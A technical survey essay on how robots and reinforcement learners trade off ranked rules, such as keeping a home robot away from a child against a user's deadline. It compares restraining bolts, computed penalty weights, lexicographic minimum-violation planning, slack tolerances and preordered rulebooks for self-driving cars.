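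As written, the Second Law outranks the Third, so a robot that applied the ranking strictly would have fetched the selenium whatever the risk to itself. The makers' adjustment and a casual order were enough to cancel that ranking. The errand has the same weakness, except that a planner that scores whole trajectories would detect that circling never delivers anything. Speedy responds only to the balance of forces at each moment.

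### Restraining bolts

In the errand, one program has both the maker's rule and the user's deadline. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that learns its own behaviour and an authority that wants to restrict the robot without knowing how it works inside. The name comes from a device in *Star Wars* that owners attach to their droids to limit what they do.

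The robot uses *reinforcement learning*. It tries actions, receives rewards and gradually finds a policy with a high total reward, without being given the transition probabilities. It describes the world through features such as its own position. The bolt uses different features, which the robot can't observe. The authority writes its rules about the bolt's features as temporal-logic formulas φ₁, …, φₘ and attaches a bonus *r*ᵢ to each formula φᵢ.

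One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It knows where the items and the people are, and it earns a reward for each delivery. It can't tell people apart or remember who has had what, so on its own it learns only to bring any item to any person by the shortest path. The authority requires it to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. Checking this takes each person's identity, age and items received, which only the bolt tracks. At every step:

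1. The robot acts, and the learner and the bolt each read their own features.
2. The bolt advances one automaton per formula. When a guest receives juice, for example, the automaton moves to a state in which that guest still needs a snack.
3. The bolt passes the state of each automaton to the learner, without the ages and identities behind it.
4. The learner receives its own reward, plus *r*ᵢ for every formula whose automaton is in an accepting state.

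The main theorem reduces all this to ordinary reinforcement learning. The states are combinations (*q*₁, …, *q*ₘ, *s*) of automaton states and the learner's own features, and the reward is *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + Σ*r*ᵢ, summed over the accepting automata. The proof starts from a larger process that also includes the hidden features and whose bonuses depend on the whole history. Adding the automaton states removes that dependence, because they store all the history relevant to the formulas. Finally, De Giacomo and colleagues drop the hidden features, arguing that the next automaton states follow from the present ones and the next hidden features, so the present hidden features are not needed.

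That final step assumes more than they state, because the next hidden features may depend on the present ones. If only the bolt can detect the child, the automaton for "always not in zone" is in its clean state whether the child is sitting on route A or playing in the garden, so the learner can't distinguish a dangerous corridor from a safe one and can only respond to the average. The party example avoids this problem because the guests sit at known, fixed tables, whose positions can stand in for their identities.

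The experiments covered two video-game players, two versions of a small robot in the children's game Sapientino, and the party robot:

| Learner | Rule in the bolt | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout paddle that moves and fires, 4 × 6 bricks | Clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes |
| Breakout paddle that only moves, 4 × 5 bricks | Clear the columns from left to right | 1 hour |
| Sapientino robot that moves in any direction | Visit two cells of each colour, in a set order of colours | 3 minutes |
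| Sapientino robot that has to turn | Visit all three cells of each colour, in a set order of colours | 1 hour |
| Party robot with two guests | One drink and one snack each, no alcohol to minors | 3 minutes |

All five learned to follow their rules, the party robot after about a minute of simulation. De Giacomo and colleagues chose each time limit so that the learner would always find a compliant policy, so the times are little evidence of how often learning fails. In Breakout, the same bolt worked on two players with different abilities, which suggests that an authority could write one rule for many kinds of robot. The learning took place in simulators, where a robot can break the rule as often as it needs to while learning.

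### Total reward and the authority's priority

The theorem guarantees that the robot can learn the policy with the best total reward, but not that this policy will put the authority's rule first. Suppose a bolt gives a bonus *r* if the robot finishes the errand without entering the child's zone, and the robot's own reward falls by 1 for each second of lateness. Route A earns 0, route B earns *r* − 30 and staying put earns *r* − 600. The robot takes route A past the child if the bonus is 20, and detours along route B if it is 40. If the user then triples the urgency, a bonus of 40 is no longer enough to keep the robot out of the zone. The bonus is also all or nothing, so once the robot has entered the zone, the bolt doesn't penalize it further for staying there.

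De Giacomo and colleagues write that scaling the bolt's rewards requires knowing only the order of magnitude of the learner's rewards, and they leave finding the right scale out of scope in a footnote. That scale decides every conflict between the authority and the user. They also acknowledge that they do not guarantee strict compliance even after training, because an authority may demand the impossible ("You can't teach pigs to fly"). But the robot with a bonus of 20 is able to keep its distance from the child, and it breaks the rule because doing so earns more reward.

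The experiments barely test the trade-off between violations and task reward. A Breakout player that clears the columns from left to right still collects the reward for every brick, so it loses little reward by following the rule.

### Punishing violations

Sometimes no bonus of any size works. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) demonstrates this with a simulated merchant that gathers wood and ore, sells them at a market and may meet bandits on the way. The restraining bolt forbids taking wood and gives a bonus *r* for every step at which the merchant has complied. A merchant that isn't near a tree complies automatically, so it can earn bonuses by wasting time.

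In their small example, the merchant earns 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells. A reward *t* steps in the future is multiplied by 0.9^*t*. The merchant can obey the rule and sell only ore, take the wood as well, or stay among the bandits for 15 steps until its injuries end the run. The middle column shows the values calculated from their formulas. The right-hand column shows the values if the bolt subtracts a penalty *r* for each violation instead of rewarding compliance.

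| Behaviour | Bonus *r* per compliant step | Penalty *r* per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sells only ore | 75.4 + 6.51*r* | 75.4 |
| Takes the wood as well | 143.0 + 5.86*r* | 143.0 − 0.66*r* |
| Stays among the bandits | −10.3 + 7.94*r* | −10.3 |

With bonuses, no value of *r* works, because *r* must be above 103.1 to make the merchant leave the wood alone and below 60.0 to stop the merchant from lingering among the bandits. With penalties, lingering earns nothing, so any *r* above 103.1 works.

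Neufeld and colleagues therefore punish violations instead. For each obligation or prohibition, they describe what counts as a violation and attach a negative reward to it. They treat a permission as an exception, with a positive reward that cancels the penalty. They also reset the automaton after each violation. Otherwise it would stay in its final state forever, and the merchant would have no reason to avoid a second dangerous area after entering a first. In the errand, a bolt of this kind could impose a penalty of *w* for each second in the zone, so the penalty for route A would again be 4*w*, and a longer intrusion would be penalized more than a short one. Setting the size of the penalties still took trial and error.

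### Computing the weights

The following year's version, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), calculates the penalties. It starts from a ranking of the norms, with the robot's own task last, and looks for the smallest weights that enforce this ranking. Convex hull value iteration first finds every policy that is best for some choice of weights, and the software picks the one that best satisfies the ranking. A linear program then minimises the sum of the weights while keeping the chosen policy ahead of every other by at least a small margin ε. Neufeld et al. prove that any policy that is optimal under the resulting weights respects the ranking.

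For the errand, the first stage keeps routes A and B and discards staying put, because no positive weights can make it the best option. The ranking selects route B, so the condition is 4*w* ≥ 30 + ε, which gives a weight just above 7.5.

In one test, the merchant's first duty was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. Every route to the market crossed a dangerous area. With only the duty to avoid danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out, much as Speedy did. With both norms and the computed weights, it crossed the one dangerous area it had to and avoided another that would have led to more resources.

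The weights were 15.5 for the first duty and 57.5 for the second. Someone who saw only these numbers would guess the opposite ranking. The first weight is probably lower because the merchant also earns money at the market, so the duty to go there needs little extra weight. This supports Wongpiromsarn's complaint about hidden trade-offs, because even correct weights can't be read as a list of priorities.

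The guarantee also holds only for the task reward used in the calculation. If the user triples the urgency, the condition becomes 4*w* ≥ 90 + ε and the old weight of 7.5 is far too low. The robot would have to recalculate the weights for every new order, or the maker would have to calculate them for the most urgent order the robot accepts. For two norms on a small map, finding the weights took about two and a half hours on one processor core, with up to 256 GB of memory. Switching a norm off temporarily takes less computation, because the robot can set that norm's weight to zero without repeating the first stage.

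### Searching for weights in Pac-Man

The exact calculation is infeasible when a robot has very many possible states. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) therefore combined the bolts with neural networks and searched for penalties by trial and error, using the video game Pac-Man. The player normally gets 200 points for eating a frightened ghost. One norm forbids eating ghosts, but a higher-ranking norm requires the player to eat one before its score reaches 100. The ideal player would therefore eat exactly one ghost per game.

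They also deliberately gave up strict priority. If avoiding collisions comes strictly first, they argue, a self-driving car will stay in the garage, because any trip carries some risk. They scored each candidate policy with the powers of *b* described above, but chose a small base, *b* = 10, so that a large improvement on a lower norm could outweigh a slight loss on a higher one. In a test with a related set of norms, raising *b* marginally improved results on the top norm but significantly worsened them on the one below.

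The results depended heavily on the learning algorithm. DQN and PPO are two standard methods for training neural networks by reinforcement learning:

| Norms in the bolt | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games that broke the duty to eat one | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 1,498 |
| Prohibition only | DQN | 0.009 | not applicable | 869 |
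| Prohibition only | PPO | 0.005 | not applicable | 839 |
| Prohibition and duty | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 44 |
| Prohibition and duty | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 909 |

PPO came close to the ideal. DQN won only 18% of its games under the two conflicting norms, and its figures suggest that it often scored too little to trigger the duty, much as a robot might avoid its duties by staying on its charger. It kept the duty in 59% of games but ate a ghost in at most 9%, so in at least half of its games it kept the duty without eating a ghost. That is possible only if its score never reached 100 in those games.

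The search replaces the earlier proof with sampling, which takes a lot of computation. Each of the 100 trials for a set of norms trained five policies, and the longest training runs took around five hours on one core, so a full search could take about 2,500 core-hours. Someone still has to choose *b*, and the bolt has to detect a violation before it can punish one. Neufeld and colleagues assumed correct labels for all game events, and they warn that wrong labels would lead to missed or undeserved punishments. In a home, a bolt that misclassified a child as a large doll during training would teach the robot to pass close to children.

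*Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) compares the original bolt with the two later versions and adds a fourth, which treats norms as expressions of human values and permits a violation when those values justify it. A robot with such a bolt might pass the child to deliver an inhaler but take the detour when delivering a magazine. For this to work, somebody must first specify which values the distance rule serves and how they compare with the user's need.

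## Ranking every rule in a strict order

With a weighted sum, a user can send the robot past the child by making the command urgent enough. Strict priority prevents this, because a lower rule counts only when the robot is choosing between options that tie on every rule above it.

### One number for each source of commands

The simplest version ranks commands by source and ignores their consequences. *Behavior coordination for self-adaptive robots using constraint-based configuration* (Molina and Santamaria, 2021) describes software for flying robots that accepts requests from several sources. Requests from the automatic task planner have priority 1, those from the human operator have 2, and those from a safety monitor have 3. A request can't stop a running task that has a higher number, so the operator can interrupt the planner but not the safety monitor. If two requests have the same number,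 the newer one wins, so a household robot that gave everyone the same number would obey whoever spoke last.

The software also uses the numbers when a component fails and some task may have to stop. It first looks for a way to keep every requested task running. If it finds none, it searches again with permission to drop tasks of priority 1, then priority 2, until it finds a solution.

This scheme is easy to explain, but it compares requests rather than their results. The developers list which tasks can't run together, such as taking off and landing. Suppose they wrote a similar list for a home robot and declared "keep away from the child" incompatible with "fetch the item". The safety monitor would take priority, and the robot would not fetch the item even by route B, which keeps away from the child. If they left the pair off the list, both tasks would run and the numbers would not help the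 robot choose a route. To choose one, the robot has to measure how badly each route breaks each rule.

### Comparing violations from the top down

We can write each option as a list of numbers showing how much it violates each rule, with the most important rule first. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which one list comes before another if it has the smaller number at the first place where they differ. Engineers also call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way.

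In the errand, each option's list is (seconds near the child, seconds late). Route A is (4, 0), route B is (0, 30) and staying put is (0, 600). The robot rejects route A on the first number. The other two tie at zero, so the robot compares their second numbers and takes route B. If the user multiplies the urgency by *u*, those second numbers become 30*u* and 600*u*, and route B still comes first for every positive *u*. With the deadline ranked above the distance rule, the robot would take route A, so neither ranking leads it to stay put.

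Strict priority also gives an answer when every option breaks the top rule. Suppose the child is running around the room. Route A would now put the robot within half a metre of the child for 4 seconds, and route B for 1 second. Staying put would do so for 2 seconds, because the child runs past the parked robot. A planner that treats the distance rule as a yes-or-no constraint finds no acceptable option. A planner that uses the ranking chooses route B because it keeps the robot near the child for the shortest time.

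That result depends on measuring the violation by degree. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro et al., 2013) cites Asimov's Laws as a motivation for ranking, but its planner assigns a reward to each temporal-logic formula and maximises the total reward for satisfied formulas. Several minor rules can therefore outweigh a major one. Rewards that double with each rank would prevent this, but the planner would still ignore how badly a formula is violated. With the child running around, all three options fail the distance formula, so the robot chooses based on the deadline and takes route A, the worst of the three for the child.

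### Planning for the least violation

A real robot has far more than three options. *Minimum-violation planning* searches through its possible paths for the one that breaks the ranked rules least. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, developed a version for driverless cars. It works as follows:

1. Engineers translate each rule into an automaton.
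2. The software adds transitions for the moves that the rule forbids and puts a price on them. The automaton for the distance rule can then pay the price and remain in "clean" instead of moving to "broken" for good, so a second breach costs extra.
3. The software multiplies the price by the duration of the move. With a price of 1, a rule's total is the least time that one would have to cut out of the trajectory to make the rest comply. For route A this is 4 seconds.
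4. The software picks random positions, connects nearby ones with curves that the car can drive, and combines this map with the automata. Each connection now has a list of costs, one for each priority class.
5. It searches for the path to the destination with the lowest list, and uses travel time to break ties.

Reyes Castro and colleagues prove that the result converges to the best path with probability 1 as the number of random positions grows, but in practice the software has to stop at some point. Their simulated car's first priority was to stay off the sidewalk, and its second was not to cross a solid centre line. The rules against driving in the wrong direction and crossing a dotted line shared third place. An early plan had a violation of (0, 2, 48.1), meaning the car crossed the solid line twice. With more computing time, the planner found a path that crossed it only once, with a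 violation of (0, 1, 25.17). A planner that stops early can therefore break an important rule more often than necessary, because it can rank only the paths it has found.

In another test, a strict order led to a long delay. With the sidewalk, direction and dotted-line rules, the planner's best path after 60 seconds of computing had a violation of (0, 0, 28.3). After 120 seconds it had found one with a violation of (0, 0, 1.6), but this path took 215.8 units of time. In the same environment, a car with no rules had reached its goal in 88.3 units by cutting across the sidewalk. Because travel time ranked last, the planner would have chosen an even longer detour if it reduced the violation further.

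The method also worked outside simulation. On a university campus in Singapore, a self-driving golf cart moving at about 10 km/h used it to enter the oncoming lane, pass a stalled car and return.

The planner applies strict priority only between classes of rules. Within a class, it uses a weighted sum, in which crossing a dotted line counts as much as ten units of time in the wrong lane. This led the simulated car to stay in the wrong lane between two obstacles instead of briefly returning to its own.

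A more serious exception is that the planner only ranks paths that reach the destination. If the errand worked this way, the robot could not stay put, and a locked door on route B would send it past the child however high the distance rule ranked. The user's destination would in effect outrank everything except the ban on hitting obstacles, which the planner also treats as absolute.

### Twelve ranked rules in one number

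The usual way to apply a strict order is to solve one optimisation problem per rule. The software minimises the violation of the top rule, holds it at that minimum, then minimises the violation of the next rule, and so on, so each added rule increases the computation time. Halder and colleagues replace the sequence with a single problem by dividing each violation into numbered levels and writing the levels side by side as one binary number.

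For the errand with the running child, we can use one level per second near the child, up to 7, and one level per minute of lateness, up to 15. Time near the child then takes three binary digits to record, and lateness takes four.

| Option | Time near the child | Lateness | Combined number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4 s: 100 | 0 s: 0000 | 1000000 | 64 |
| Route B | 1 s: 001 | 30 s: 0001 | 0010001 | 17 |
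| Option C | 2 s: 010 | 600 s: 1010 | 0101010 | 42 |

The robot takes route B because it has the lowest score. Lateness can add at most 15 to the score, while each extra level of time near the child adds 16. This weighted sum can keep the strict order with a finite weight because lateness has a cap and time near the child increases in whole levels.

Halder and colleagues tested their planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with twelve ranked rules. The car's physical limits and the ban on collisions came first, followed by making way for ambulances, and keeping to the schedule came last. The planner took 0.38 seconds on average, against 4.9 seconds for the older method of solving the rules one by one. The older method also found no feasible solution in 51.3% of scenarios. In the remaining scenarios, the two methods produced plans of nearly the same quality. The failure rate was high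 partly because their implementation of the older method used the same random sampling as the planner and had to discard every sample that missed the minimum already fixed for a higher rule.

How violations were measured also affected the driving. In one scenario, a car at a junction had to leave its lane for an ambulance. When the measure depended only on duration, the car drove off the road and didn't return. Halder and colleagues combined duration with distance from the lane, which made the car move aside and quickly come back.

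They have not yet tested the planner on real roads, and it assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity. They also recommend that a human operator or an automated checker approve each manoeuvre that breaks a rule, with a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval is refused. The planner would then use the ranking only to propose which rule to break, and the operator or checker would have to be available to approve it.

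### Ranked tasks for motors and joints

A robot can sometimes work on a lower-ranked task without interfering with a higher one. In *Situated Robot Design with Prioritized Constraints*, Muyan-Özçelik and Mackworth (2004) built a robot, Ainia, that chases and kicks a red ball. It has four ranked constraints: get the ball into the camera image, centre it, turn the base the way the camera is pointing, and drive to the ball. An arbiter decides which command each motor receives, and a lower constraint controls a motor only while the higher ones are satisfied. Once the ball is centred, the camera motors keep it there while the base turns and drives. If Ainia loses sight of the ball, the base stops driving and the robot uses its motors to search.

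Robot arms allow a finer division, because one joint can help with several tasks at once. Let *q̇* be the list of joint speeds and *ẋ*₁ the speed that the first task requires. A matrix *J*₁, the Jacobian, converts joint speeds into task speeds, so the robot needs *J*₁*q̇* = *ẋ*₁. Many arms have more joints than the task requires, which leaves many solutions. The pseudoinverse *J*₁⁺ gives the one with the smallest joint speeds. Engineers then use the matrix

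*N*₁ = *I* − *J*₁⁺*J*₁,

where *I* is the identity matrix. It removes from any joint motion the part that would affect the first task. With a second task that requires speed *ẋ*₂ and has the Jacobian *J*₂, the full command is

*q̇* = *J*₁⁺*ẋ*₁ + (*J*₂*N*₁)⁺(*ẋ*₂ − *J*₂*J*₁⁺*ẋ*₁).

The bracketed term on the right is what remains of the second task once the robot is carrying out the first. The factor before it achieves as much of this remainder as possible, using only motions that do not disturb the first task.

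For example, suppose a robot's base rolls along a line and its arm extends along the same line. The gripper's speed is the sum of the two speeds, so *J*₁ = (1, 1). The first task is to hold a cup still under a tap, and the second is to roll the base back at 0.2 m/s to let a child through. The formula gives −0.2 m/s for the base and +0.2 m/s for the arm, so the arm extends as fast as the base retreats and the cup stays under the tap. If the second task were to move the cup, *J*₂*N*₁ would be zero and the robot would ignore that task.

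Between these two cases, the formula can produce dangerous speeds. If *J*₂*N*₁ is a very small number, such as 0.01, its pseudoinverse is 100, and the robot may try to move its joints very fast to make slight progress on the second task. Engineers usually prevent this by damping the inverse, which makes the robot lag on the second task but doesn't disturb the first.

The formula also assumes that every task specifies an exact speed. A rule to stay at least 0.5 m from a child doesn't, because it doesn't restrict a robot at the other end of the room. For such limits, engineers can solve a ranked optimisation problem, such as Arnström and Garofalo's, that allows inequalities. If either approach accounts only for the present moment, it can keep an arm away from the child now but leave it trapped against a wall a few seconds later.

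### The robot that never leaves

When outcomes depend on chance, the robot can't predict exactly how much each option will violate each rule, so a lexicographic Markov decision process compares expected violations. Let *V*₁(π) be the expected violation of the top rule under a policy π, and *V*₂(π) that of the second rule. The software finds the policies with the lowest *V*₁, then picks the one among them with the lowest *V*₂.

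Suppose the child is sitting still again, but there is a 1% chance that she gets up and spends one second within half a metre of a robot on route B. The expected violation is 0.01 seconds for route B and 0 for staying put, so the robot stays put. It would do so whether the errand was for a magazine or an inhaler, and even if the chance were one in a million. Neufeld and colleagues' self-driving car stays in the garage for the same reason.

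If there is also a 2% chance that the child will walk up to the parked robot and stay for a second, staying put has an expected violation of 0.02 seconds, and the robot takes route B. But a robot that can go anywhere could lower its expected violation further by driving into an empty storeroom and closing the door. Under a strict order, it would prefer the storeroom to any errand that carried even a slight risk.

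One remedy is to require the robot to complete its task, as Reyes Castro and colleagues do. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) describes a 2015 method by Lacerda and others that comes close to this. The method first maximises the probability of completing the task, then maximises the probability of making progress, and finally minimises the expected cost. The robot would leave its charger, but it would also take route A even if that route were only slightly more likely to succeed.

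Li and colleagues' own method ranks whole outcomes and then averages the ranks. Suppose the first preference in the errand is to keep away from the child, and the second is to deliver within 60 seconds or, failing that, within 90 seconds. Keeping away and delivering within 60 seconds is rank 1, keeping away and delivering within 90 seconds is rank 2, and keeping away without delivering is rank 3. Ranks 4, 5 and 6 are the same three delivery results with a breach of the distance rule. The dissatisfaction score is the rank divided by 7, and the robot minimises the score's expected value.

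Route B has an expected score of (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 5)/7 = 0.29, and staying put scores 3/7 = 0.43, so the robot leaves. But it would still choose route B at any chance of a breach below one in three. That threshold results from the equal spacing of the ranks, not from anyone's choice, and it changes with the number of categories for lateness. If the maker used ten categories instead of three, with route B still in the second and staying put in the last, the robot would accept any chance of a breach below 80%. The ranking is strict when outcomes are certain, but averaging over uncertain outcomes turns it back into a weighted sum.

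Halder and colleagues' levels would not free the robot either if a maker applied them to expected violations. Their lowest level contains only a violation of exactly zero, so an expected violation of 0.01 seconds falls into a worse level. The maker would have to widen the lowest level to include small risks.

### Adding slack

*Slack* is a tolerance that the maker adds to a ranked rule. The software keeps every policy with *V*₁(π) ≤ *V*₁* + δ, rather than only those with the lowest expected violation *V*₁*, and the next rule decides among them. With δ = 0.02 seconds, route B (0.01 seconds) and staying put (0 seconds) both qualify, and the software chooses route B because it is less late. Route A, at 4 seconds, is far outside the tolerance, and the user can't make it qualify by raising the urgency, because the first comparison doesn't include urgency.

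The software can apply the slack to the whole errand or to each decision, and the results differ. Checking each decision is easier to compute, but excess violations add up, so if the errand has 90 decisions, each may add only 0.02/90, or about 0.0002 seconds. Choosing route B adds 0.01 seconds in one decision, so the robot rejects it and stays put, even though the errand as a whole would be within the slack.

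Applying the slack to the whole errand avoids this but can make the best policy random. Suppose the maker sets δ to 0.005 seconds. Always taking route B exceeds this limit, but a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between route B and staying put has an expected violation of exactly 0.005, and it delivers more often than a robot that always stays put. However, a user who gives the same order twice in the same situation might get a delivery once and a refusal once. The maker can require a policy without coin tosses, but then the robot always stays put at this tolerance.

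### Learning ranked rules

Lexicographic reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a robot that doesn't know the probabilities. Since no single reward number can represent a strict order in general, the robot learns to estimate violations of each rule separately. At each step, it keeps only the actions whose estimated violation of the top rule is within the slack of the lowest estimate. It then filters the remaining actions by the next rule in the same way.

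A learner needs slack even if its designer would accept no risk. It estimates each action's safety from a limited number of trials, so two equally safe actions will almost never have exactly the same estimate. Without slack, random error would determine the choice between them, and the lower-ranked rules would hardly ever affect it.

The estimates are even less reliable for rare events. If the child gets up on 1% of trips, a robot that has taken route B 100 times has a 37% chance of never having seen it happen. Its estimate is then zero, so it keeps using route B. After a single incident, its estimate becomes 0.01, and without slack it stops using the route. Two identical robots in identical homes could therefore differ for months, with one using route B and the other avoiding it.

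With a slack of 0.02 seconds, a robot stops taking the route only if it has seen at least three incidents in 100 trips. About 8% of robots would see that many and wrongly conclude that the route is too risky. They would have difficulty discovering the mistake because they would no longer take the route and collect new evidence. A larger slack reduces these errors but also allows routes that really are more dangerous.

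### Setting the tolerance

If the user could set the slack, strict priority would protect the child no better than a weight with unlimited urgency. A user who chose 4 seconds would get route A. Whoever is responsible for the rule therefore has to set the slack, which for the errand means the maker or a regulator. Setting a slack is easier than choosing a weight. A slack of 0.02 seconds is an amount of time near a child, and a safety engineer can discuss it without knowing what the robot will fetch or how urgently the user will need it.

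The number applies to every errand, so the risk adds up. A robot that takes route B ten times a day makes 3,650 trips a year, and at a 1% risk it will come too close to the child about 36 times. The maker could instead set a limit for the whole day. If that limit were 0.1 seconds, the robot could take route B ten times but would have to refuse the eleventh trip. The user would see it refuse an errand it had been doing all day, and the robot would have to explain that the earlier trips had used up the daily limit.

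An average also doesn't show how severe a violation can be. An expected violation of 0.02 seconds could come from a 2% chance of spending one second near the child, or from spending a full minute there on one errand in 3,000. Risk measures, which weight rare and severe outcomes more heavily than an average does, can distinguish these cases.

Within the tolerance, the rule has no priority. If one route has no risk and another has an expected violation of 0.019 seconds but arrives half a second sooner, the robot takes the riskier one. With a weighted sum, the robot would at least compare the extra risk with the time saved. The maker can limit this problem by allowing the slack only when no lower-risk route reaches the user, but then the robot may accept very long delays to avoid very small risks.

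Some tolerance is useful even without chance. Halder and colleagues give the example of two plans with violations of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). A strict order selects the first because of a difference of 0.001 in the top rule, although the second is far better on the lower one. Treating such small differences as ties seems harmless, but it can lead to a circle if the robot compares plans in pairs. Suppose the slack is 0.02 seconds and there are three routes:

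| Route | Expected time near the child | Lateness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 s | 30 s |
| Q | 0.015 s | 20 s |
| R | 0.030 s | 10 s |

Q beats P because they tie on the distance rule and Q is faster. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R because their difference of 0.03 seconds on that rule exceeds the slack. The robot can avoid this circle by measuring the slack from the safest route only. P and Q then qualify, and the robot takes Q. If someone then closes a door on P, which the robot was not going to use, Q becomes the safest route and the limit rises to 0.035 seconds. R now qualifies, and the robot switches to it, which doubles the expected time near the child.

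Fixed levels like those of Halder and colleagues prevent both problems, since each route's level doesn't depend on the other routes, but they have sharp boundaries. If one level ends at 0.02 seconds, 0.019 counts as equal to 0.001 but not to 0.021. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that a plan that is better under the strict order can rank worse once levels replace the exact values. In 10,000 random test problems, this error shrank as they made the levels finer. But finer levels bring back the sensitivity to tiny differences that the levels were meant to remove, so the maker still has to decide what difference in risk to a child is too small to matter.

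## Ranking rules in layers set by law, maker and user

A strict order requires somebody to rank every pair of rules, and lawmakers may not want to. In an example from Konstantin Slutsky, a mathematician at Iowa State University, a law makes avoiding harm to people and property the top priority for self-driving cars but leaves open whether staying in the lane matters more than staying away from the curb. A *rulebook*, which Censi and colleagues developed for nuTonomy's cars, allows such gaps. It combines a set of rules with a *preorder*, a ranking that can leave some pairs of rules uncompared and give others equal rank. The maker can fill the gaps later, and a user can add a task without undoing the rankings that the law or the maker has set.

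### Comparing two trajectories

Each rule *r* gives a trajectory *x* a violation score *r*(*x*), such as the number of seconds the robot spends too close to a child. Two rules can have equal rank, one can rank above the other, or their relative rank can be left undefined. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. In symbols, whenever *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a rule *r*′ above *r* with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*). Trajectory *x* is strictly better than *y* if *x* is at least as good as *y* but *y* is not at least as good as *x*.

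When the ranking has no gaps or equal ranks, this comparison gives the same result as a strict order. Suppose instead that the ranking leaves the distance rule and the errand's deadline uncompared. Route A does worse than route B on distance (4 seconds against 0), route B does worse on lateness (30 seconds against 0), and no higher rule makes up for either difference, so neither route is at least as good as the other. Staying put is strictly worse than route B, because the two tie on distance and staying put counts as 600 seconds late. The robot can therefore rule out staying put without weighing the child's safety against the user's time, but it still has to choose between A and B.

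### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. It has four possible trajectories, and for simplicity three of the rules give only 0 or 1:

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: is blocked by the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: passes close to it within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
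| c: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d: crosses the boundary on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them and are uncompared.

Trajectories b, c and d are all strictly better than a, because they avoid the blockage and no other rule ranks as high. Trajectory c is strictly better than d because it is shorter and otherwise the same. Trajectory b passes too close to the obstacle, while c and d cross the boundary. Blockage is the only rule that ranks above both the clearance and boundary rules, and all three trajectories tie on it, so the rules don't rank b against c or d. The shorter path of b doesn't help it, because length ranks below clearance.

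The car may therefore take b or c, but not d, since c is strictly better than d. Being uncompared is different from being equally good, because if b and d were equally good, c would also have to be strictly better than b.

### Three permitted changes

An engineer can change a rulebook in three ways without reversing any strict preference between trajectories:

- **Adding a priority.** If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst becomes b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, it becomes c, d, b, a. Both orders keep every preference from the original rulebook.
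- **Merging rules of equal rank.** The combined score has to rise whenever either violation rises, as a weighted sum with positive weights does. Using only the larger violation is not allowed. Violations of (3, 1) and (3, 0) would both score 3, and the preference for (3, 0) would be lost.
- **Adding a rule at the bottom.** The new rule must rank below every existing one.

Censi and colleagues prove that each of these changes preserves every strict preference already fixed. When a new rule is added at the bottom, any *x* that was strictly better than *y* must do better on at least one existing rule. That rule ranks above the new one, so *x* remains strictly better however badly it violates the new rule.

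Adding a rule anywhere else can undo earlier decisions. A new top rule overrides everything below it, and a rule added beside an existing one can have the same effect after two more steps. Suppose a rulebook contains only the distance rule, so route B is strictly better than route A. An engineer adds the deadline beside the distance rule instead of below it, leaving the two rules uncompared. This makes the routes uncompared too, so the preference for route B is already lost. The engineer then makes two permitted changes, giving the rules equal rank and merging them with weights of 5 and 1. Route A now scores 20 and route B scores 30, so the robot takes route A and passes the child.

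### Three layers in the errand

Suppose the law forbids a home robot from hitting people. The maker's distance rule ranks below this prohibition, and the user's deadline ranks last. None of the three options involves hitting anyone, so they tie on the law's rule. Route B and staying put are both strictly better than route A on the maker's rule, and by the theorem, no user task can reverse this. The deadline decides only between route B and staying put, as it did under the strict order, and the robot takes route B.

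Makers can build up larger rulebooks in the same way. Censi and colleagues suggest starting from an international rulebook and adding regional rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. The rulebook in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

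Layers can also limit how a maker ranks rules. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as ranking passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. If a legal rulebook already required staying on the correct side, the maker could add comfort only below that rule. The car would then have to drive through any puddle it couldn't avoid within its own lane.

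### Leaving room for the user's task

The guarantee also protects rules that hardly matter. Suppose the maker adds a rule against driving on deep carpet, measured in metres, to reduce wheel wear. Route B crosses one metre of carpet and staying put crosses none, so staying put is now strictly better, whatever the user has ordered. The robot would leave her without her inhaler to avoid driving over one metre of carpet. She can't prevent this by stating a higher urgency, because her task has to go below every rule already in the rulebook.

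The maker has to allow for such cases in advance. It could have the software build a new rulebook for each order, starting with the law and the distance rule, then adding the user's deadline and finally the carpet rule. Because each rule is added at the bottom, the theorem still applies, even when the maker ranks some of its own rules below the user's.

Another solution is to include a rule about delivery time from the start, ranked below the distance rule but not ranked against the carpet rule. The user then adds the missing priority, for example by ranking delivery above the carpet for an inhaler and below it for a magazine. With either solution, she still can't send the robot past the child.

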